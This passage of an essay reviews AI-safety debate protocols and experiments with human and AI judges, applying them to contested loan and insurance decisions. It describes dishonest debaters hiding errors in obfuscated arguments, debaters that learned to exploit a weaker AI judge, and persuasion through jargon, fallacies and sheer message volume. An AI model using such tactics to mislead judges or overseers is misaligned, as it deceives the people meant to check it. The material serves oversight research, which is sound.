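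Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, then supports this by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so the opponent can say only that there is an error somewhere.

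Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Suppose a debater is defending a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, so that a false claim always produces one true and one false claim, and a true claim produces two true ones. Six rounds produce 64 claims, exactly one of which is false, and anyone who knows no more than the debater has to treat each as equally likely to be the false one.

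If the judge can check only one step, the critic now has to guess at every split, and on average it reaches the false claim once in 64 attempts. In the other 63, the judge checks a true claim and rules for the wrong side. A judge with enough time could read all 64 claims, but 30 rounds would produce more than a billion.

The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments whose flaws nobody can point to. An honest debater may need a long argument in which every step has to hold, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains an error somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed without saying where. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

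A lender acting in good faith might defend a refusal with a long chain of statistical inferences, each of them plausible. The applicant's advocate may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, for instance because the applicant has repaid every loan for twenty years, but be unable to say which inference failed. An advocate with a hopeless case could also claim that there is an error somewhere in the chain.

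### Writing out every step

Researchers have since designed debates for systems with limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic then names one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

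Obfuscation fails under these rules because the critic can examine every step. It would find the false debt at step 23 of the lender's 64 steps and report it, without having to guess which half to search.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also allow for steps that people disagree about. In one of their examples, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a clear methodological flaw. It has to estimate the chance that a person would see such a flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes the estimate, the question goes to a group of human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if small changes in such estimates cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion.

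The protocol assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a written argument exists which people could in principle check in full. The second assumption is demanding because a capable system may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people could judge may be too long for the system to write out.

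A benefits office that applies a written formula can easily meet the requirement. A credit model can't, even though its calculation is explicit. Suppose one step multiplies the number of recent credit applications by −0.37. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the multiplication, but nobody can establish by judgement that −0.37 is the right weight, because it came from training on past loans.

### Making the proposer find the flaw

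In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to the idea of breaking a large claim into smaller ones without writing everything out, but they change who has to locate the disagreement. The prover, who defends the original claim, divides it into subclaims. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than looking for the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

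An obfuscated argument no longer helps the prover. If neither side knows where the error is, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any one of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who suspects that a large program has bugs may be unable to find one, but can ask for tests and withhold approval until enough of them pass. They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also always win if it can find what they call a stable argument, whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

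An argument with 64 steps, like the lender's, can easily fail that test. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. If each has a 98% chance, the figure falls to about 27%. Hardly anyone can tell a 98% likelihood from a 99% one, so the conclusion depends on differences too small to judge, and the estimator can defeat the argument even if every step is correct.

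This failure is tolerable when training an AI system, because the researchers lose only a useful answer. In a dispute, when one party's argument fails, the other party wins. A lender that has to justify its refusal takes the prover's role and loses if its justification is fragile. If the applicant has to prove an error instead, she becomes the prover and loses if her argument is long and delicate, even if it is correct. The burden of proof would therefore decide many of the cases that neither side can resolve.

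### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and the proposer loses if the objection is correct. If the critic doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the structure of the argument. The process repeats with the chosen subclaim, and at the end a person judges one small claim.

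Their main example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 60 papers and the proposer says 40 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 30 do, so the proposer must have misrepresented at least 10 of the 40. A critic who picks one of the 40 at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false statement, without knowing where to look. With ten independent picks, the critic finds one about 94% of the time.

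Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 in this example, matching the 1 in 4 chance. For an argument in which all 64 steps must hold, it is 64, because if only one step is wrong, a random pick has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it. When subclaims have subclaims of their own, the chances multiply. Two levels of the majority kind give at least a 1 in 16 chance on each pass, so the debaters have to repeat the procedure more often.

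The protocol offers firmer guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the two sides must agree at the start on how the subclaims support the conclusion, and the person who judges the last subclaim must be right. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better on the same problems. A long argument in which every step matters therefore remains hard to verify, unless the critic can find the error by some other means. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and lets the judge question a single AI system. According to Li and colleagues, its methods work when a few wrong human answers would not change the result, or when the answers follow a strict mathematical pattern,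 so fragile arguments remain a problem even without an opponent to exploit them.

For an AI advocate, these results favour challenges that rest on several independent pieces of evidence, or on one error it can point to. A judge can easily assess proof that the lender recorded the wrong debt. The judge can also check a claim that most of the applicant's last 24 payslips contradict the income on file, just by opening a few.

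### Which assumptions hold in a real dispute

Debate needs opponents of similar strength. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute, which researchers can prevent by using two copies of one model. Nobody arranges for a company and its customer to use the same model, and doing so would not fully solve the problem, because the critic in a doubly-efficient debate also needs enough computing time to go through everything the proposer has written.

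The debaters also need access to the same evidence, and the judge has to know that it is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a tossed coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Much of the evidence an advocate would need is similarly unavailable. The police who saved only the first few facial recognition matches left no evidence to settle a dispute about the others, and if a lender withholds its records, nobody can check its description of step 23.

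The advocate may not need complete access, though. In the game with the cat photograph, each debater may reveal only one pixel to the judge. If the liar misstates the colour of a pixel, the honest debater can reveal that pixel and win, and the threat of this keeps most statements about the picture accurate. A company might likewise give a more accurate account of its decision if, once it had committed to that account, the advocate could demand one original record of its choice. This would help less than in the game, because the debaters see the whole picture and know which pixel to choose, while an advocate that has never seen the company's records may ask for the wrong one.

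A debate can establish whether a lender copied a debt wrongly or a benefits office misapplied its own income limit, because those questions have correct answers. If the dispute is over whether CK would have paid for her phone contract, the debaters can only argue about how well the evidence supported the prediction, and the judge will never learn whether it was right.

Many disputes are about a standard rather than a fact. The lender that counted parental leave as a career break and the applicant who objected might agree on every date in her employment history but disagree about what should count as a break. Narrowing that disagreement won't let a judge settle it by looking something up. Barnes and Christiano met a mild form of this problem when their debaters argued about the meaning of a physics question. They appointed a "question-definer", who ruled on the meaning without seeing the debate.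 In the parental leave case, such a ruling would decide the whole dispute.

The theory usually avoids the problem by treating human judgement as the standard of correctness. When a standard is contested, it is unclear whose judgement counts, because an employee of the lender, a discrimination lawyer and a regulator may all give different answers. Asking a group of raters, as in the caffeine example, would show what share of people regard parental leave as a career break, but the applicant may argue that the majority is treating her unfairly. A debate could separate the issues. Once both advocates agree on the dates and the rule the lender applied, the judge can see that only the rule's fairness is in dispute, and can send that question to somebody with the authority to answer it.

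Another assumption is that the judge is reliable on small questions. Irving and colleagues cite research on belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open what happens if human judgements are wrong on some questions. Because debaters choose where the argument goes, a judge who errs on 2% of small questions may be wrong much more often if a skilled debater can steer disputes towards that 2%. For example, if a company's reviewer always believes the company's records, the company's system can exploit that bias in every dispute.

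Breaking a dispute into small questions can also make it harder to judge the evidence as a whole. Irving and colleagues note that many judgements require weighing several kinds of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. For example, no single fact settles whether it is sensible to lend to an applicant who has a short work history, a large deposit and a parent who will guarantee the loan. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could state an overall summary for the opponent to challenge, but they are unsure that this works when the considerations cannot simply be added together.

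Debate assumes that training has made honesty the winning strategy, and of its assumptions this one fits disputes worst. In the debate game, each system chooses its own answer, so both can choose the truth. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument, where the sides are fixed. An applicant's advocate will argue that the refusal was wrong, and the lender's system will argue that it was right, whatever their own analysis shows. Both will probably be general-purpose models without the long training in debate that is supposed to produce an honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues also expect that if only winning counts, a losing debater may try risky or misleading arguments because it has nothing to lose, and an advocate with a weak case is in that position from the start.

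Debate's procedure for narrowing a dispute also applies to contested automated decisions. Two AI systems arguing for opposite sides from the same records can narrow a disagreement over a 64-step calculation to one entry in a credit file, which the judge can read without trusting either system. The theory does not guarantee that they will do this honestly when the records are incomplete or the final question is a matter of opinion.

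### How much an objection tells the judge

The mere fact that a capable system objects gives a judge stronger evidence that something went wrong if the system is selective about when it objects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies proposer-critic debates, in which one system gives an answer and a critic then says whether it agrees, so the critic is free to find nothing wrong.

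Suppose that 15% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and that a critic of this kind objects to 90% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones. Of 1,000 refusals, 150 are wrong and the critic objects to 135 of them. It also objects to 170 of the 850 correct refusals. That makes 305 objections, of which 135 are justified:

P(wrong | objection) = (0.90 × 0.15) / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.135 / 0.305 ≈ 0.44

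The critic's objection raises the chance that a refusal is wrong from 15% to about 44%. When the critic accepts a refusal, the chance falls to about 2%, or 15 of 695. But more than half of the critic's objections are mistaken, so a judge who reversed every refusal the critic objected to would make 185 errors, overturning 170 correct refusals and leaving 15 wrong ones in place. A judge who never reversed a refusal would make 150.

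If an advocate objects on behalf of all 1,000 clients and 150 of the objections are justified, the chance of an error after an objection is 15%, the same as before it. However capable the advocate is, the judge learns nothing from the objection itself, and only the content of the argument can help. If the advocate says that step 23 turned €1,200 into €12,000, the judge can check this in the file, and the advocate's partisanship no longer matters. If the judge cannot check the argument, the chance stays near 15% unless something else about the case changes it. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims instead of taking them on trust.

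By making it easy to complain, AI advocates may make a complaint weaker evidence that a refusal was wrong. Suppose a lender refused 1,000 people, 150 of them wrongly, and complaining took an evening's work. If 40% of the people wrongly refused complained, and 10% of those correctly refused, the lender would receive 60 justified complaints and 85 unjustified ones, so about 41% of complaints would be justified. If software files a complaint for everyone, that figure falls to 15%. The 90 people who had good grounds but never complained would now get a hearing, but reviewers would have less reason to take any particular complaint seriously before reading it.

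### Advocates that decline weak cases

An advocate could make its presence informative again by turning some people away. If it accepted 90% of people who were wrongly refused and 20% of those who were correctly refused, each refusal it contested would again have a 44% chance of being wrong. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with its cases.

This would hurt the people the advocate declined. Of the 695 it turned away, 15 would have a good case. If those 15 complained on their own and the reviewer knew the advocate had declined them, the reviewer would start by giving each complaint a 2% chance of being right instead of 15%. Their evidence would also tend to be the hardest for software to recognise, because they have unusual jobs or incomplete records, for example, and a credit model may well have misjudged them for the same reason.

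Selection also works only if the reviewer knows the advocate's record. A new or unselective advocate could otherwise pass for a careful one, and people turned down by one service can go to another that accepts everyone. Somebody would have to identify each advocate and track its results.

An advocate could state how confident it is instead of turning clients away. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters need a reason to state probabilities accurately. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% probability and a dishonest one says 99.99%, a rule that picks whichever estimate turns out closer to the truth will favour the exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities and heavily penalises overconfidence when a claim turns out false. A regulator could score advocates similarly over thousands of cases. But where nobody ever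 learns whether a refusal was right, the regulator could score them only against the rulings, and advocates would learn to predict the judge's prejudices along with the merits. An advocate that told the judge its client had a 10% chance would also be giving evidence against that client.

An AI advocate could take every client but put forward only grounds that a judge can check, and tell the client privately when it has found none. The judge would then receive, for example, one disputed entry in a credit file instead of twenty possible objections, and a client with a weak case could still complain in her own words.

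## What experiments show about judges who hear AI arguments

Researchers test debate by giving judges questions whose answers the researchers already know and counting how often the judges get them right. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. A company that defends its refusal to a reviewer, with no reply from the customer, is in much the same position as the consultant. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy is therefore a rough measure of what an AI advocate could add.

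### Evidence the judge could not see

In the early experiments, the debaters had usually read a long text that the judge had not, and the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first used human debaters and consultants. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single consultant, and consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. When AI systems argued instead, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a consultant. Michael and colleagues attribute this at least partly to their AI systems' poor arguments for wrong answers, which meant that a dishonest AI consultant did little to mislead judges.

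In 2024, Khan and co-authors found that debates between stronger AI systems helped weaker judges who could not see the text being debated, and that making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Kenton and co-authors then tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these problems. Debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

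The likely reason is that a quotation from a hidden text gives the judge a fact she did not have. A consultant can quote too, but will quote only the passages that favour its answer, while in a debate the opponent supplies the others. A judge who can already see everything gains no new facts. The debaters can only help her reason about what she sees, and deciding whose reasoning is better may be as hard as the original question.

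An appeals officer is between these two positions. She may be allowed to open the whole file but have time to read only ten pages, so an advocate that points her to the right page still tells her something new. But both debaters in the experiments had read the text, whereas an advocate often has to argue about records that only the company has seen.

Elasky and colleagues also object that the researchers in the early comparisons often made the consultant defend an answer it would not have given. This makes consultancy look worse than it has to be as a way of supervising AI. The problem is smaller when someone contests a refusal, because the company's system will presumably defend the refusal whether or not it would have made the same decision.

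### Judges who start out wrong

A reviewer often has an opinion before she hears any argument, especially if the software's decision is the first thing she sees. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research and then decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three rounds of at most 100 words each.

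Participants first gave their general view of the subject, such as whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. About half were right. Participants then chose one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence, read the debate and chose again.

The 507 participants took part in five separate experiments, and the main result comes from the 92 who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. In another experiment, 80 people questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than among the people who read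 a debate.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges were still often wrong. They had started below 50%, probably because Carro and colleagues had deliberately written plausible false statements. Someone answering 92 such questions by coin toss would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time, so the experiment does not show that people did better than chance after the debate. Among those who began with a mistaken general view, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

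*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covered a subject on which people have much stronger opinions. Its 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it, assessed factual claims about the disease. They could question the AI systems, which cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the second difference could be due to chance.

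The danger of hearing only one side was greatest for judges who started with the right answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, the AI system argued for a false answer to a judge who had initially chosen the true one, and the judge gave up the true answer in about half of them. In the debates, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their initial confidence. These results suggest that a reviewer who correctly suspects a lender has misread an applicant's employment history could easily be talked out of it if she hears only from the lender's AI system. They also suggest that an advocate for the applicant would make this less likely.

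In both studies, the researchers told each debater which side to take, just as the sides are fixed in a real dispute. A judge learns nothing from the mere fact that an advocate objects if that advocate always objects, so the participants must have learned from what the debaters wrote. This is encouraging for AI advocates because it suggests that partisan arguments can help a judge even when neither side would ever concede.

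### Several reviewers instead of one

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. After collecting individual answers, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. When they combined each group's answers and gave more weight to the more confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

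Voting can help because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 35%. A vote makes a group of mostly mistaken judges worse, so it is useful only if the debate has already brought most of them round to the right answer. Judges who read the same debate are also not fully independent, since an argument that misleads one of them may mislead all three.

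In a separate experiment, discussing the debate did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A complaints office that wanted a second and third opinion could therefore have three officers read the case and vote separately, without meeting to discuss it.

It would be cheaper to let one officer decide and bring in others only if she is unsure. Across the experiments in which people read a debate and then answered the same question, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers from people who rated their confidence at 75 or more. This arrangement would work only if the officer had heard both sides. In the consultancy experiment, people's confidence rose but their accuracy did not, so an officer who had heard only the company might be very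 sure and still wrong.

### AI systems as judges

A company that receives thousands of complaints may want an AI system to rule on them. Carro and colleagues had both AI systems and people judge their debates. The table shows how often several of the AI judges chose the true statement before and after reading a debate, when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant change |
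|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people, but debate barely improved their accuracy. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably seen the facts in their training data and so had little to learn from a debate. In a dispute over a private file, a model cannot have learned in training whether an applicant's parental leave appears in a lender's records. The table therefore gives no reason to expect an AI judge to be more accurate than a human officer on such a question. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, was much less accurate after hearing the arguments than before, which is a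 reason to be wary of using cheap models as judges.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a particular view of the subject, correct or mistaken, and the results again varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to 50%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges had to answer from their assigned view but also revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated particular people, including their backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. Those judges reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same kind of AI judge when it was not given a person to imitate.

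When Carro and colleagues made panels of AI judges from copies of one model, panels of seven did no better than panels of three, and requiring panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three that did not have to agree, a lone judge whose instructed view was correct gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while one whose instructed view was mistaken switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were also told to imitate different personalities, so the mix of models may not fully explain the gain. Still, a company that runs the same model three times on a complaint should not present the result as three independent reviews.

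Elasky and colleagues give the most detailed account of when a critic helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and criticised answers and a weaker one judged them. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. In three pairings, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, where the judge hears no critic. It made no difference in the other two.

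Most of the gain came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For example, the critic could name an input on which the proposed program would fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. An advocate does much the same when telling a reviewer which entry in a credit file is false.

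In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did not reliably check the critic's claims. Both conditions for a gain were missing in the same pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the need for both as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The judges in the unsuccessful pairings checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, because they treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. If human reviewers react the same way, an advocate might make an overworked officer less careful, since she could repeat the advocate's objection, or the company's reply, without opening the file.

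Elasky and colleagues also tried removing the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the proposed answer and one critique. This made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. The finding may not carry over to disputes, because their critic was free to agree with the proposer, whereas an advocate objects in every case. The judge in a dispute may therefore need to see the company's reply to find out which objections hold up. If the finding does carry over, one well-prepared objection would achieve nearly as much as a long correspondence, with far less effort.

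### How far the judge can fall behind

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems of widely varying ability debate and judge, and measured how often the judge picked the right side. More capable judges generally did better, although their ability made little difference on one of the four sets of questions. More capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading a judge.

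Engels and colleagues measure the gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11. They fitted curves to their debate results and estimated how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones, using several stages if necessary, all of which had to succeed. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The chance falls closer to 50% as the gap grows.

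The 51.7% figure is extrapolated from fitted curves and applies to a chain of AI judges. In measurements of single debates, the judge's ability seemed to matter more than the debaters', which would be a reason to spend money on better reviewers rather than limit how capable an advocate may be.

Other findings are hard to reconcile. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and co-authors found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model. The first finding would explain why the smallest models in Carro's study did badly. But people improved, even though they were probably the furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these subjects. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters, and because people and AI systems differ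 as judges in many other ways.

### Manipulative rhetoric and long messages

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can change a judge's decision in a debate. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI system accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect, both using only facts from the story. They then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to lock in the judge's first impression. The side using the technique sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

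Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty person, with a small bonus for being right. On average, they chose a side 8.6 percentage points more often when it used manipulative techniques than when it argued plainly (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few participants to establish the effect of any one of them.

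Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in practice. Liu and colleagues first tried the debates on six AI models and kept a manipulated version only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or complained about the jargon, though such replies are the main protection a debate is supposed to offer. On the other hand, the AI systems used these techniques only because the researchers told them to, and a system trained to win might discover better ones. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and co-authors trained debaters against a weaker AI judge in 2026, and the debaters learned to exploit the judge even as its accuracy rose. A company that kept adjusting its system to win more complaints could get a similar result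 without intending to.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. About 30% correctly said which side was biased, and 11% named the technique. Those who identified the biased side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). This suggests that a reviewer who is told what to look for might resist the manipulation better.

The order of the speakers may also matter. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier. If the effect is real, it would usually favour the company in a dispute, because its decision comes first and the customer has to reply.

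Long and rapid messages can also persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after chatting with a human or AI system that tried to persuade them of it. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI system, narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

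The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI system to the length and speed of a person's messages. It normally wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A conversation with the unrestricted system contained about 37 fact-checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

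These conversations resemble consultancy, since nobody argued the other side, and most of the questions were about political opinions that have no correct answer. They show that an AI system can change people's minds by sheer volume, but not whether it would lead an official to a wrong ruling. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not help the losing side in an appeal, because the effect has to last only until the officer signs the decision.

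For an office that hears appeals, a limit on the length of submissions might therefore help more than a warning about AI. An officer who receives forty claims will find it harder to check any of them, and a limit of five would make the advocate choose which ones to send. But a strict limit could shut out a client with a complicated case, such as somebody with three employers and a disputed debt, so the officer would need to be able to ask for more.

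### An appeals officer with a real file

The people who judged debates about fusion or fictional crimes were volunteers from online panels who gave each case a few minutes. An appeals officer knows the rules and sees hundreds of similar files, and her decisions may be appealed further. Her experience should help her recognise a standard excuse or an implausible payslip, but she can still be biased. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional judges were also influenced by irrelevant starting figures and made errors with statistics. An officer may also come to trust the decision system through experience, particularly if she works for the company that uses it.

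The experiments also presented true and false answers in equal numbers, whereas most refusals may well be correct. Suppose that 15% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and that an officer judges both correct and wrong refusals with 57.6% accuracy, as people did in Carro's main experiment. Of 1,000 refusals, she would reverse about 86 of the 150 wrong ones, but also about 360 of the 850 correct ones. A real officer would know that most refusals are correct and would demand better evidence before reversing one, so she would reverse fewer correct refusals but miss more wrong ones. The experiments did not measure how well people balance these two kinds of error.

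Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because they needed to count correct judgements. Their results therefore apply to disputes of fact, such as the size of a debt, and hardly at all to disputes over a standard or a prediction. An advocate might still change the officer's mind in those disputes, but these experiments can't show whether the decision would be better.

The results are most relevant to disputes that a document can settle. In Liu's study, participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as a suspect's motive. This is a correlation, and the physical evidence may have been clearer in some stories. But it agrees with Elasky's finding that AI judges benefited from a critic when they checked its claims. An officer who checks the dates in the employer's letter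 against the lender's file depends much less on how well either side argues than one who reads two summaries and picks the more convincing.

The comparison with consultancy may also exaggerate how much an AI advocate would help. In consultancy, nobody argues against the AI system, but a customer without an advocate can still write to the company herself, and a clear letter with the right document attached may help her as much as an AI system would. None of these experiments had an untrained person argue her own case against an AI system, so none measured how much an advocate would change her chances.

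A complaints office could test how an AI advocate's submissions affect its officers' decisions. It could take old files in which it knows the decision was correct, insert errors such as a duplicated debt into some of them, and give them all to its officers. Some officers would see the customer's letter and others an AI advocate's submission. Both groups would also see the company's reply. The office could then count how many errors each group found and how many correct decisions each group reversed.

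## What AI-written complaints and appeals have achieved

People use AI systems to write appeals against health insurers and complaints about banks, and some of the results are on record. Most of these AI advocates only draft a letter for the person to send. The recorded results do not separate automated decisions from those that employees made, but they give some idea of whether AI help gets people a better result.

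### From a denial letter to a filed appeal

An American health insurer can refuse to approve a treatment in advance (a denial of prior authorisation) or refuse to pay for it afterwards. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, for some types of claim, to an independent reviewer. At least three services use AI to write these appeals.

Holden Karau, a software engineer, built Fight Health Insurance after a series of disputes with her own insurers. According to BGR, patients scan their denial letter, and the AI system drafts appeal letters that they can edit. They can print and send the appeal themselves or pay the service $5 to fax it, according to the company's press release on InsuranceNewsNet, *AI Tool Fight Health Insurance Goes Viral*. The fax option matters because, as Karau told Managed Healthcare Executive, the healthcare industry still exchanges many records by fax, and many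 patients no longer own a printer.

The company trained its system on databases of appeals and medical review decisions. Patients otherwise pay nothing, and the company makes money by selling a professional version to medical practices, health systems and drug companies' patient-access departments, which help patients get medicines.

Counterforce Health works in much the same way. The patient uploads the denial letter and insurance documents, and the system writes an appeal letter. Triage Cancer offers a free tool based on this system, which adapts the appeal letter to the patient's coverage and the stage of the appeal. Counterforce is also developing a system to phone insurers on the patient's behalf. A third company, Claimable, began with rheumatology cases and later added denials of drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound.

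In Fight Health Insurance's basic service, the patient reviews the draft herself. She can correct the date of an operation, but she will probably struggle to judge whether a medical study supports her treatment, or to notice if the system has invented the study.

There is little evidence of success. Karau won more than 90% of about 40 appeals of her own, according to a BGR article reproduced in beSpacific's *Free site uses AI to help you fight health insurance claim denials*, and those wins gave her the idea for the service. Because she was experienced and chose which denials to fight, her success rate is weak evidence of how well patients do with her software. Managed Healthcare Executive describes all three services but gives no success rates.

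### How often appeals succeed anyway

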